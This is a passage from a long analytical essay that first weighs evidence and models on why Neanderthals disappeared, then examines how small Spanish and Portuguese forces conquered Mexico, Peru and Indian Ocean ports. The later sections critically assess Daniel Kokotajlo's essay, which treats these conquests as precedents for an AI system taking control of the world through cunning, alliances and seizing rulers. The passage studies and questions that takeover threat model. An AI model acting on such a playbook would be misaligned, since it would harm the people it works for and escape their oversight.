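Some living people also have the archaic version, as Roberto Herai, Katerina Semendeferi and Alysson Muotri pointed out in a 2023 comment on the paper. Carriers are rare, but nobody has shown that they think differently, so the gene does not cleanly separate the two species.

Muotri had earlier made a similar case for another gene, NOVA1, which controls how cells edit the messages from many other genes, in work with Trujillo and colleagues. *Reintroduction of the archaic variant of NOVA1 in cortical organoids alters neurodevelopment* (2021) reported that organoids with the archaic version were smaller and had rougher surfaces. Maricic and colleagues objected that the gene editing used to make the organoids could have damaged one copy of the gene, which might by itself explain the changes. In 2025 Tajima and colleagues gave mice the modern version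 and found that their calls changed. Of 650,058 people in one genetic database, only six lacked the modern version. The gene may well have mattered in human evolution, but experiments on mice and organoids can't show how well Neanderthals talked or planned.

### What brain volume can show

*Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered* (Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) compares the reported differences in brain regions with differences among living people. Schoenemann and colleagues used the same stretching technique to compare brain scans from the United States and China. In 9 of 13 regions, the two modern samples differed more than Neanderthals reportedly differed from the *Homo sapiens* of their time. Few researchers would call the differences between Americans and Chinese evolutionarily important, so Schoenemann and colleagues see no reason to treat the Neanderthal differences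 that way.

They also estimated that the differences would produce a cognitive gap of at most 0.14 standard deviations, or about two IQ points. With a gap that large, a person picked at random from the abler population would outscore one picked from the other population 54% of the time.

A small gap between averages has more effect at the extremes. With a normal curve and a gap of 0.14 standard deviations, the share of people at least three standard deviations above the *Homo sapiens* average would have been about 1.6 times as high in *Homo sapiens* as in Neanderthals. Such people matter in Henrich's model, where everyone copies the best performer. But population size would have mattered far more. According to *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025), there may have been only a few thousand Neanderthals and 10 to 100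 times as many *Homo sapiens*. That alone would have given *Homo sapiens* more exceptional people by the same factor, though most of them lived in Africa and never met a Neanderthal.

In *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers*, Ogihara told Scientific American that "even a small average difference" could matter over many generations. Small differences in growth compound, so a population that grows 1% faster per generation than its rival gains a sevenfold advantage in 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. But there is no evidence that a gap of 0.14 standard deviations would produce even that 1%.

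The 2026 result is good evidence against inferring a weaker mind from a differently shaped skull, but much weaker evidence that the two minds were equal. Schoenemann told Live Science, in *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests*, that the correlations between brain anatomy and cognition are "very weak". A weak correlation makes the predicted gap in cognition small, but it also means the real gap could be much larger than volume suggests. Two brains can have regions of the same size and differ in their connections or the timing of their growth. The stretching technique can't detect such differences, because it starts from a modern brain and assumes the Neanderthal one had the same layout.

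News reports disagree on whether each modern sample contained 100 or 200 people, but either is enough to estimate an average. The fossil samples are a bigger problem because they contain only four skulls in each group, so chance alone could easily shift the difference between the averages by 0.7 standard deviations.

Neanderthals made fire, glue and clothing, and may have painted caves in Spain. Villa and Roebroeks (2014), in *Neandertal demise*, found no support in the archaeological record for the idea that Neanderthals were inferior to *Homo sapiens* of the same period. Later *Homo sapiens* left many more ornaments and figurines, but living peoples also differ in this way, so the difference does not show a cognitive advantage.

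### Four models of the disappearance

A demographic explanation rests on population size, isolation and chance, without a difference in ability. Kolodny and Feldman (2017) offer perhaps the simplest one in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration and random species drift*. It works roughly as follows:

1. Europe has room for a fixed number of bands, all of them Neanderthal at first.
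2. Every so often a random band dies out, and another random band splits and fills its place. Neither species has an advantage.
3. Now and then a *Homo sapiens* band arrives from outside. No Neanderthal band leaves to settle in Africa.

If there is room for 100 bands, the descendants of a single newly arrived band have a 1% chance of eventually filling every place. The chance that at least one band succeeds rises to 63% after 100 separate arrivals and 95% after 300. Because the Neanderthals in the model have no reserves outside Europe, they must eventually disappear. In most of the simulations they were gone within 12,000 years, according to *New Thoughts on the Extinction of Neanderthals* (Archaeology Magazine, 2017).

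Kolodny and Feldman explain the replacement of Neanderthals mainly by one-way migration. Their explanation does not require *Homo sapiens* to be cleverer, but it does require a large *Homo sapiens* population elsewhere that keeps supplying migrants. This kind of replacement is also slow. Estimates reported in IFLScience's *Neanderthals were likely just as smart as us* put the two groups' overlap in Europe at 2,600 to 5,400 years.

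In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 Neanderthals over 10,000 years, with no *Homo sapiens* present. They included three dangers that conservation biologists know from rare animals. The first is inbreeding, which lowers the survival of children. The second is "Allee effects", in which births fall as the population shrinks because scattered people struggle to find mates. The third is chance, such as a run of years in which few daughters are born.

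Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest population. Trouble finding mates could wipe out populations of up to 1,000 if no more than a quarter of the women gave birth in a given year. All three dangers together could wipe out populations of every size.

This shows that Neanderthals could have disappeared without a rival, but it would be a strange coincidence if they just happened to do so around the time *Homo sapiens* arrived. They had survived for 300,000 years, through several ice ages. If their chance of dying out had been 20% in every 10,000 years, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in 800. Something must have made them more vulnerable near the end, and the arrival of *Homo sapiens* is an obvious candidate.

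Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016) do give *Homo sapiens* an advantage in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*. They start from a standard ecological model of two species that eat the same food. In its simplest form, each population grows at a rate proportional to

1 − (total people of both species)/(number the land can support with that species' culture)

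Suppose that the land can support 1,000 Neanderthals, and that better tools would let it support 1,500 *Homo sapiens*. A band of 50 arrives. The growth rates below are percentages of the fastest possible rate:

| *Homo sapiens* | Neanderthals | *Homo sapiens* growth | Neanderthal growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, with no cultural lead | 1,000 | −5% | −5% |
| 50, with the lead | 1,000 | +30% | −5% |
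| 590, with the lead | 580 | +22% | −17% |

In Gilpin and colleagues' model, the newcomers win even though the Neanderthals outnumber them twenty to one at the start. In the full version, culture also depends on population size, as Henrich argues. A small group gradually loses its cultural lead unless it grows quickly enough, so the newcomers do best when population changes faster than culture. The results are similar whether the lead comes from accumulated knowledge or from a better ability to learn. The model therefore can't show whether culture or cognition gave the newcomers their lead, but it does show that a small group can beat a large one without being cleverer.

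Amadei, Lin and Fattorini suggest that the Neanderthals merged into the *Homo sapiens* population. They assume largely separate Neanderthal tribes of 500 to 1,000 people that each repeatedly take in a few *Homo sapiens* immigrants. If immigrants make up 1% of a tribe in each generation, the Neanderthal share of its ancestry falls to 37% after 100 generations and to 1% after 460, or about 11,500 years. The team itself estimates, in a passage quoted by The Debrief, that this process could have replaced nearly all Neanderthal genes "over 10,000–30,000 years".

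Ancient DNA is evidence against this account. *Reconstructing the genetic history of late Neanderthals* (Hajdinjak et al., 2018) found no sign of recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry in five of the last Neanderthals, who should have had a good deal of it by then if the account were right. Smithsonian Magazine's *Did Homo Sapiens Really Outsmart Neanderthals?* puts Neanderthal DNA at about 1.7% of the genome in living Europeans and 1.8% in Asians. If *Homo sapiens* had absorbed most of Europe's Neanderthals, Europeans should have more of it than East Asians, unless later migrants to Europe diluted it. Interbreeding certainly happened, but it probably wasn't how most European Neanderthal groups disappeared.

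### Genomes and simulations from 2026

Inbreeding has been a popular explanation because some Neanderthals came from very small groups. National Geographic's *The last days of the Neanderthals* describes a lineage from Mandrin Cave, in southern France, that stayed genetically isolated from other Neanderthals. In June 2026 Bossoms Mesa and colleagues reported a contrasting case in *Nature*. They sequenced DNA from 27 remains from at least 11 Neanderthals, according to Nature Asia. Most of the sites are in Belgium's Meuse Basin, and these Neanderthals lived less than 52,500 years ago.

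Almost none of the Neanderthals studied had parents as closely related as first cousins. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) quotes Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, as saying that the population "does not seem to be dying out". This weakens explanations that make inbreeding the main cause. It weakens Vaesen's model as a whole less, because bad luck and a shortage of mates can end a genetically healthy population. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The last Neanderthals in northwestern Europe had greater genetic diversity* wants data from other regions before ruling out low diversity across Eurasia.

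A study from spring 2026 seems at first to contradict the Meuse genomes. Fotiadou and colleagues used mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to child. They found that most late Neanderthals descended from a single population that emerged in south-western France around 65,000 years ago, according to a University of Bordeaux summary. Popular Archaeology's *Population dynamics of late Neanderthals* reports their estimate that numbers fell sharply from about 45,000 years ago and reached a minimum about 42,000 years ago.

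Both findings can be true. Mitochondrial DNA is inherited only from the mother, so one maternal line can take over while the rest of the genome stays varied. People in a small population can also limit inbreeding by finding partners in other bands. And the best-preserved Meuse genome belonged to a woman who lived about 45,000 years ago, when the population was only beginning to shrink. A late crash makes Vaesen's model more plausible, since it would explain why Neanderthals became vulnerable after surviving for so long. But *Homo sapiens* had already reached Europe by then, so the date fits competition just as well.

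If finding partners in other bands was important, the distance between bands should have mattered. In *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026) mapped the areas that would have suited each species in warmer and colder periods, and the routes between them. Good habitat survived the cold periods, so they doubt that climate alone ended the Neanderthals. But the best Neanderthal areas were less well connected than those of *Homo sapiens*. Burke told ScienceAlert that social networks "act as a safety net", through which people in trouble can get information, partners and temporary access to another group's land.

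Burke and colleagues think the causes differed by region. In western Europe, *Homo sapiens* moved into the Neanderthals' best areas and may have played a more active part in their disappearance. In the south-east, where connections between areas were weaker, bad luck and absorption could have been enough to explain it. These findings give some support to three of the four models in different places, but the networks are inferred from habitat. Two areas with an easy route between them may have had little contact if their inhabitants were hostile.

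*Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal* (Vidal-Cordasco, Marín-Arroyo and colleagues, November 2026) combines climate, food and migration in one simulation. The team used past climates to estimate plant growth, then the mass of grazing animals, and then how many people each area could feed after other predators had taken their share. In the simulation, bands of Neanderthals and Homo sapiens moved, grew and died out as these limits changed. The team ran it 15,520 times under different assumptions.

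In simulations, climate alone rarely wiped out the Neanderthals. Rueda's *Por qué desaparecieron los neandertales* (2026) reports that they died out in only 2% of runs in which the *Homo sapiens* population stayed small. By contrast, *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) describes a group of 12,982 runs, 98.2% of which ended without any Neanderthals. Rueda also reports that mobility helped Neanderthals, who died out in 16% of runs when they ranged widely and much more often when they did not. The 16% must refer to a small subset of runs, because Neanderthals died out in more than 80% of all runs.

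These percentages depend on which assumptions the team chose to try, so they are not the probability that the real Neanderthals would die out. Comparing the runs is more informative. The presence of *Homo sapiens* made extinction more likely even without any built-in selective advantage, as Kolodny and Feldman had argued. This counts against the idea that the Neanderthals would probably have died out anyway. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, a 2025 simulation of Spain and Portugal, is more compatible with that idea, because cold periods could wipe out the Neanderthals there, but only if their population was already fragile.

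### *Homo sapiens* groups that also died out

*Homo sapiens* left Africa several times before it replaced the Neanderthals, which suggests that a better brain was not enough. Burke and colleagues note that only the most recent dispersal, which began around 60,000 years ago, led to permanent settlement in Europe. A skull fragment from Apidima Cave in Greece may be 210,000 years old, though not everyone accepts that it belonged to *Homo sapiens*. People with largely modern skeletons lived at Skhul and Qafzeh, in what is now Israel, between about 120,000 and 90,000 years ago, but by 60,000 years ago the region's inhabitants were Neanderthals. At Mandrin Cave in France, a child's tooth and some small stone points suggest that *Homo sapiens* visited about 54,000 years ago, after which Neanderthals returned.

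Those who attribute the Neanderthals' disappearance to the intelligence of *Homo sapiens* can reply that the early people at Skhul and Qafzeh may have failed because they did not yet have fully modern minds. *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz, 2018) found that *Homo sapiens* braincases reached their present roundness only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

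This explanation does not work for later groups. People who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis, in Germany, and Zlatý kůň, in the Czech Republic, belonged to a small population that left no known descendants. They carried DNA from the same episode of interbreeding with Neanderthals as everyone outside Africa today, so they had separated from the ancestors of living Eurasians only recently. A man from Ust'-Ishim, in Siberia, and another from Peștera cu Oase, in Romania, also belonged to lineages that ended. The Oase man had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations back.

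These people disappeared even though they had much the same brains as their relatives who succeeded. That fits Kolodny and Feldman's model, in which most arrivals fail and the side that can keep sending more eventually wins. It also shows how dangerous it was for a group to be small, whatever its species.

### Why one population was larger

Most specialists already favoured population size as an explanation before the evidence of 2026. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt, 2021) reports a survey in which 216 specialists rated possible causes of the disappearance from 0 to 6. The Neanderthals' small population scored 4.44 on average, social advantages of *Homo sapiens* 3.19 and cognitive advantages 2.19. These ratings are opinions, and the causes do not exclude one another, so a researcher could give small population a 6 and still think that the Neanderthals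 were few because they were worse at something.

Genetic evidence confirms that Neanderthals were few. *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans over the past 200,000 years* (Li et al., 2024) estimates that there were about 2,400 breeding adults, though the full population would have been several times larger. *Tenfold Population Increase in Western Europe at the Neandertal-to-Modern Human Transition* (Mellars and French, 2011) compares sites in south-western France from before and after modern humans replaced Neanderthals. It concludes from the number and size of the sites, and the density of stone tools and animal remains, that the population rose about tenfold. Critics replied that people who make more tools or move camp more often leave more behind without being more numerous.

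Part of the difference in numbers may have been luck. *Homo sapiens* had most of Africa to live in, while ice repeatedly shrank the Neanderthals' range. Neanderthals were also more heavily built, and if each needed 10% more food than a *Homo sapiens*, the same land would have supported about 9% fewer of them. Sewn clothing, a wider diet or ties with distant bands could also have raised the number of *Homo sapiens* that an area could support.

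Small differences of this kind could have grown through feedback. Rueda reports that *Homo sapiens* reached densities up to 25% higher in the November simulations. In Henrich's formula, 25% more learners add 0.22β to the change in average skill each generation, which could be enough to keep a skill that would otherwise decay. With better skills, a population can then feed more people. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (2026) describes how this feedback can leave populations in one of two stable states, small with simple culture or large with rich culture. Two populations of equal ability could end up in different states because of where they happened to live.

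A cognitive advantage could also have started the process. More accurate learning helps a group keep and improve its skills, as having more learners does, so a slightly better brain might have led to a much larger population and left much the same archaeological record. The timing makes this a less likely explanation of the change. For over 100,000 years, *Homo sapiens* had no lasting success against the Neanderthals. Some African populations had separated from the rest by 200,000 years ago, and their descendants learn languages and mathematics as well as anyone. The much greater success of *Homo sapiens* after 60,000 years ago is therefore more likely to have come from something people could learn from one another, or from population growth itself, than from a new gene.

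## How small Spanish and Portuguese forces won

Between 1510 and 1533, the Portuguese seized major ports around the Indian Ocean and the Spanish overthrew the two largest states in the Americas, usually with no more than about a thousand of their own men at a time. These small forces did far better than the several small groups of *Homo sapiens* that entered Neanderthal Europe and left no descendants.

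### Three campaigns

Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 200 to 300 Cuban and African slaves, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to the University of Idaho's *Aztec Empire in 1519*. In September he reached Tlaxcala, a city-state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo (2021) recounts in *Native conquistadors* that the Tlaxcalans first fought Cortés and then became his allies. In November the combined force entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés took the ruler, Moctezuma, hostage and tried to govern through him.

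The governor of Cuba had not authorised any of this and sent a larger force to arrest Cortés in the spring of 1520. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated it and recruited the survivors. While he was away, the men he had left in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died in the fighting, and on the night of 30 June the Spaniards fled along a causeway under attack from hundreds of canoes. *How numerous were Cortés's forces and how diseased the Mexicans?* quotes Bernal Díaz, one of Cortés's soldiers, who counted more than 870 Spaniards and 1,200 Tlaxcalans killed or captured in five days. Only 440 Spaniards got back to Tlaxcala, with 20 horses, seven muskets and no gunpowder. Smallpox then swept through central Mexico. Cortés and his allies spent the winter and spring winning over or defeating the cities around the capital. They besieged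 Tenochtitlan from late May 1521, and it fell on 13 August.

Pizarro had even fewer men, 168, when he reached the Inca city of Cajamarca in November 1532. A few years earlier an epidemic had probably killed the Inca ruler, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. Atahualpa, who governed the north, had just defeated Huascar, who ruled in Cusco. *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* (Covey 2019) describes the encounter between Pizarro and Atahualpa as an ambush under cover of diplomacy. Pizarro offered to fight for Atahualpa against his enemies and invited him to a meeting. Atahualpa came on a litter, with an unarmed bodyguard that sang as it cleared the road. The Spaniards were hiding in the buildings around the square, and one witness remembered some of them wetting themselves from fear. They charged out, massacred the bodyguard and captured Atahualpa.

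Atahualpa filled a room with gold and two with silver as ransom, but the Spaniards executed him in 1533 and crowned another Inca prince. They entered Cusco later that year with the help of Huascar's supporters, who saw them as allies against Atahualpa's generals.

Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's outposts in Asia from 1509, wanted to control Indian Ocean trade by holding the ports it passed through. He captured Goa early in 1510, lost it within months, waited out the monsoon on his ships and retook it in November. He captured Malacca in 1511, failed to take Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513, and secured Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, in 1515, the year he died. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimates in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles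 his enemies had more cannon than he did.

The differences between these campaigns help to separate the causes:

| | Mexico, 1519–21 | Peru, 1532–33 | Indian Ocean, 1510–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500 at first, about 1,000 at the siege | 168 at Cajamarca | Usually about 1,000 |
| Enemy weapons | Stone blades, bows and slings | Clubs, slings and copper-tipped axes | Steel, horses and cannon |
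| Epidemic | After the first entry into the capital, before the siege | Some years before Cajamarca | No important role |
| Local allies | Tlaxcala and other city-states | Huascar's side in the civil war | Local rivals of the port's rulers |
| Ruler taken hostage | Yes | Yes | No |

### Who fought at Tenochtitlan

New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* puts the Spanish force at the siege at 900 to 1,300 infantry and about 90 cavalry, with 16 guns. At least 80,000 local allies, and perhaps as many as 200,000, fought beside them. If there were 1,000 Spaniards, they made up between 0.5% and 1.2% of the attackers. An article on myths about the siege, published by Oxford University Press, puts the Spanish share at under 1%. About 20,000 allies were killed, compared with 450 to 860 Spaniards.

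The upper end of the usual estimates for the defenders, 100,000 to 300,000 warriors, is hard to believe. Tenochtitlan had at most about 200,000 inhabitants, according to Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*. If a quarter of them were men of fighting age, the city could have raised about 50,000 warriors. Friendly towns sent more, but many of those towns changed sides before or during the siege. Together, the few Spaniards and their allies may well have outnumbered the defenders.

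Even the Spaniards' most useful machines at the siege depended on allies. Their shipbuilder organised the construction of 13 brigantines, small warships with sails, oars and cannon, and thousands of Tlaxcalan porters carried the timbers over the mountains. The ships then took control of the lake around the city.

The figures for Cajamarca are also misleading. Time's *Guns, Germs and Steel by Jared Diamond* (2011) repeats the statement that Atahualpa's men outnumbered Pizarro's by 476 to one, which implies an Inca army of 80,000. But most of Atahualpa's veterans were still in camp outside the city when the Spaniards attacked, and the people in the square had come for a ceremony. The ratio describes the odds the Spaniards would have faced in a battle, and they took care to avoid one.

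The Incas were also a tiny minority in the empire they ruled. Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*, puts the ethnic Incas at about 100,000 in a population of 8 to 10 million, or little more than 1%. They too had depended on subject peoples to fill their armies. An outsider like Pizarro could therefore gain control of a large population by replacing the small group at the top, without defeating everyone below it.

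In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, the historian Jason Dyck (2024) writes that the question of how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge indigenous armies is "misleading". Recent historians ask instead how people with very different aims came to fight on the same side. But a full account must also explain how the small force survived long enough to gain allies, and how Spain ended up ruling those allies.

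### Steel, horses, guns and ships

The historian Matthew Restall thinks guns contributed little to the Spanish conquest (*Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, 2003, reproduced in part in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors*, 2012). The Spaniards had few cannon and no good roads to move them on. Their handguns had to be rested on a support and needed dry powder, which was hard to keep in a humid climate. A soldier was lucky to fire once before he had to use the gun as a club or drop it for a sword. Pizarro had only a dozen handguns, according to PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*, but their noise frightened people who had never heard gunfire.

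Restall considers the steel sword more valuable than a horse, a gun and a war dog combined. It was longer than Andean clubs and axes and did not shatter like the volcanic glass in Mexican weapons. A Spaniard could fight for hours, kill many opponents and come away with bruises and light wounds. The military historian John Guilmartin likewise denies that any single factor explains Spanish success in combat, but he thinks the other advantages worked within a "tactical matrix" that hand-held blades had established. A horseman, for example, could break up a formation, but swordsmen on foot still had to hold the ground.

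After his 2020 essay, Kokotajlo read a long history of both conquests and graded his earlier predictions in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He ranked horses first, ahead of steel armour, steel weapons and guns, but wondered whether the brigantines belonged higher, since they may have been necessary to win the siege.

The best evidence that horses mattered comes from Otumba, a battle on open ground during the retreat from Tenochtitlan. The Spaniards had some 20 horses and almost no working guns. Aztec commanders wore conspicuous costumes, and a few riders reached the enemy leader and killed him, after which his army broke up. On the causeway a few days earlier, horses had been little help, and most had died. The value of each weapon therefore depended on the terrain, so no ranking of weapons is likely to hold for a whole campaign.

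Armour also gave the Spaniards an advantage, but a smaller one than it might seem. Their steel helmets stopped most blows from clubs, and the Incas' quilted coats did not stop steel weapons. But many Spaniards replaced their hot, rusting metal armour with local quilted cotton jackets, soaked in salt water to toughen them, according to the World History Encyclopedia. Bernal Díaz's figures imply that about two thirds of the Spaniards in his count died or were captured during the retreat, even though they had the best weapons in Mexico. This contradicts the encyclopedia's description of the conquistadors' weapons as "all but invincible".

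Albuquerque's enemies already had steel, horses and gunpowder, so none of this explains his victories. Kokotajlo says the Portuguese had better ships, armour and cannon, but not dramatically better. Their ships gave them a larger advantage at the coast than they would have had inland, because Albuquerque could choose where to attack, bombard a port from the water and escape if the landing failed, as he did when he first lost Goa. A land power such as Bijapur had far more soldiers than Portugal, but it could not easily bring them all against a harbour fort supplied by sea.

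Ocean-going ships gave the Spaniards similar protection. Cortés could lose most of his men and still receive more from Cuba and Spain, while no Aztec army could attack Cuba. The Spaniards could therefore survive defeats that would have destroyed a local city-state.

### Epidemics and their timing

Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, probably with the force that came to arrest Cortés, and broke out in Tenochtitlan that autumn. By then the Spaniards had made an alliance with Tlaxcala, entered the city, held Moctezuma hostage and been driven out. So the epidemic cannot explain how they first gained power, but it came before the siege and could have affected the outcome.

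Weapons and Warfare's *Tenochtitlán, June 30, 1521* states that smallpox killed 40% of Mexico's population within a year. Nobody took a census, so the figure is a rough guess. Smallpox also struck the Aztecs' enemies in Tlaxcala, so we can't infer that the Aztecs became 40% weaker relative to their enemies. If 200,000 people faced 100,000 before the epidemic and each side lost 40%, then 120,000 would have faced 60,000 afterwards, and the ratio would still have been two to one.

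The epidemic could also have helped Cortés less directly. It killed Cuitláhuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, about 80 days into his reign. It also killed other leaders throughout the region, and Cortés gained influence by helping to choose their successors. Most adult Spaniards had caught smallpox as children and were immune, so their share of the surviving soldiers rose. An epidemic can also damage coordination. In the simple model from the start, where power is the number of people times their ability times the share who act together, a society that loses 40% of its people keeps 60% of its power, or 30% if confusion also halves the share who act together.

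In Peru, disease mattered mainly because it led to war. An epidemic spread south from person to person ahead of any Spanish army and probably killed Atahualpa's father, though historians still argue about whether it was smallpox. The epidemic left the empire with two claimants, Huascar and Atahualpa, two armies and new hatreds, and Pizarro arrived just as one side was winning. A year earlier he would have found the two at war with each other, and a few years later he might have faced a single secure ruler.

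Disease did more to help Spain keep Mexico than to help it win the siege. The World History Encyclopedia puts Mexico's population at 25 million in 1520 and 3 million in 1556, though the first figure is one of the highest historians have proposed, and violence and forced labour contributed to the fall. On these figures, if the first epidemic killed 40% of the population, 15 million people were still alive at the time of the siege, and the population then fell by another four fifths by 1556. Local powers that might have hoped to outlast the Spaniards shrank every decade, while more settlers kept arriving.

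### Captured rulers

Cortés and Pizarro each seized a ruler soon after meeting him. Covey points out that this was a familiar Spanish practice. Ballads about medieval heroes celebrated the capture and ransom of nobles. Spanish forces captured King Francis I of France at Pavia in 1525, and Pope Clement VII surrendered to soldiers of the Spanish king, Charles V, in Rome in 1527. Francis and Clement both gave money and concessions in return for their freedom.

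Holding Atahualpa hostage gave the Spaniards time. He spent eight months in captivity, still holding court and giving orders, and his generals did not attack while he was alive. During those months about 150 more Spaniards reached Cajamarca, nearly doubling Pizarro's force. People in a centralised state were used to obeying orders from the top, so whoever held the ruler could use the existing government. The historian Alistair Hennessy notes that the centralised Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly, while hunting and forest peoples remained unconquered for centuries.

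The method was less reliable in Mexico. Moctezuma's captivity lasted for months, but he gradually lost authority, and his people chose a new ruler once they decided to fight. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Restall doubts that Moctezuma was really a prisoner for most of that time, because the story depends heavily on Cortés's letters. Cortés had a strong reason to tell the king that Mexico had already submitted, since he could then say that the later war was to suppress a rebellion.

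When Pizarro captured Atahualpa, Huascar still held the title of Inca ruler in Cusco. Pizarro knew this from coastal lords and Inca messengers, and he began to treat Atahualpa as the sovereign only after Atahualpa's men had murdered Huascar. Pizarro then killed Atahualpa and crowned a prince whom the Inca nobility would accept, which made him useful to the losing side of the civil war. This probably helped him as much as capturing Atahualpa had.

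### What earlier conquests had taught

By the time Cortés sailed, the Spaniards had been invading inhabited islands for decades. They had finished conquering the Canaries in 1496 and had occupied much of the Caribbean. The journalist Mark Stevenson also points to their seven centuries of war against Muslim states in Spain, and to their experience of Mediterranean naval warfare, which helped in the battle for the lake. But the war in Spain had ended in 1492, 27 years before Cortés landed, so few of his soldiers can have learned much there at first hand. The Spaniards' experience in the Caribbean was more recent and more relevant. They had learned there to look for local quarrels, find interpreters and capture chiefs.

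Pizarro could also learn from the conquest of Mexico. Kokotajlo concluded from his reading that Pizarro interviewed Cortés before the expedition, and that the Incas had heard nothing about the fall of the Aztecs. Veterans, letters and rumours travelled around the Spanish Atlantic within months, but Mexico and Peru had no regular contact. In Henrich's terms, the Spaniards belonged to a larger collective brain, at least where conquest was concerned. Albuquerque could also draw on earlier experience, since Portuguese captains had been raiding and building forts along the African coast for most of a century.

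Messengers kept the Aztecs informed about Cortés from his arrival on the coast. But the Aztecs had to learn by losing battles what cavalry could do to their commanders, how cannon worked against walls, and why long pikes would have helped against horses. Adam Herring, a specialist on early Andean art quoted by SMU, similarly thinks the Incas were overconfident because they did not understand what horses and metal weapons could do. This kind of ignorance is a lack of inherited knowledge and is not evidence of how quickly a person can learn.

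### Kokotajlo's explanation

Kokotajlo begins his essay by asking how Spain and Portugal won before the scientific and industrial revolutions, with weapons that were better than their enemies' but far from irresistible. He wrote it to argue that an AI system would not need overwhelming technology to take control of the world. He is not a historian and worked at first from Wikipedia articles, but he explains his reasoning clearly enough for others to test it.

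Kokotajlo's main test is a thought experiment in which Cortés finds 500 local warriors, gives them all his equipment, trains them to use it expertly and leaves. The warriors would have known the country and its languages far better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken over Mexico. He concludes that equipment alone does not explain the result, and attributes the rest to "strategic and diplomatic cunning". The conquistadors knew when they could break a promise, whom to approach for help and how to talk their way out of a battle they would lose.

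The experiment shows that equipment was not enough, but it changes other factors besides cunning. Cities that feared Tlaxcala would have hesitated to follow five hundred armed Tlaxcalans. The Tlaxcalans would also have had no ships bringing reinforcements and replacement horses, and no protection from smallpox. They might have been content to destroy Tenochtitlan and go home, which they could quite possibly have done with 80,000 of their own people behind them.

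Kokotajlo's later reading supports the idea of superior cunning less than the essay did. He had predicted that the Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning, and he later graded this "unclear". The Aztecs made mistakes, such as letting Cortés into the city, but Kokotajlo could not tell how unreasonable these were at the time. The Spaniards also made mistakes, including the massacre at the festival, which nearly destroyed them. Kokotajlo's predictions about information did better. He judged that the Aztecs understood Spanish tactics less well than the Spaniards understood Aztec tactics, and that the Incas knew nothing of Mexico. Experience therefore describes the missing factor better than cunning does.

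Historians disagree about how able Cortés was. Restall, quoted by HistoryNet, calls him "a mediocre captain" who was lucky to survive, while Fernando Cervantes calls him "the most able of the conquistadors" in Mexico News Daily's *Historian's book strives to better understand Mexico's Spanish invaders*. The pattern across three campaigns does not depend on who is right. As Kokotajlo points out, it would be a strange coincidence if one small part of Europe had produced so many exceptional commanders in a single generation.

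That remark also rules out inborn ability as his explanation, and the other explanations in these debates don't need it either. Restall and Guilmartin discuss swords, disease and alliances, and Diamond begins with crops and animals. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall treats the supposed superiority of the Spaniards as a myth that supports all the others. In one popular version, the Aztecs took the invaders for gods. Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), traces this story to a book published in 1552 by Cortés's former secretary, who had never been to the Americas. Atahualpa was not unusually gullible for walking into a trap, either. He had tens of thousands of soldiers nearby, and the 168 strangers had offered to serve him. His captors had also recently seen a French king and a pope taken prisoner.

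### The argument over disease

The strongest criticism of Kokotajlo's essay concerned epidemics. Matthew Barnett and other readers replied that Old World diseases had wrecked American societies, and that Portugal, without such help in Asia, took only ports. A society that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, so its power can fall by much more than its population. Kokotajlo answered that Albuquerque had won without an epidemic, and that even after losing 90% of their strength, the American empires would have been far stronger on paper than their invaders. He still added the caveat that small forces can win "in times of chaos & disruption, at least".

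He later withdrew it. After reading three long history books, he wrote that his original claims had been correct. He gave three reasons in his notes on Mexico. Cortés had effectively ruled the country for months before smallpox arrived, the disease killed his allies as well as his enemies, and the Aztecs' new ruler seemed as capable as the one who had died. He estimated that without the epidemic Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning, and possibly more than 50%.

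Those numbers suggest that a small force could have won without disease, but they don't show that disease made little difference, so they don't fully support the withdrawal. Restall names disease, native disunity and Spanish steel as the main causes, and thinks such expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of them had been missing. If Cortés had a 10 or 20% chance of winning without smallpox, both views are right. The claim that Cortés had already ruled Mexico is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from the account he sent to the king. At least one of Kokotajlo's sources, William Prescott's nineteenth-century history, repeated the claim, and Dyck wants historians to escape that book's influence.

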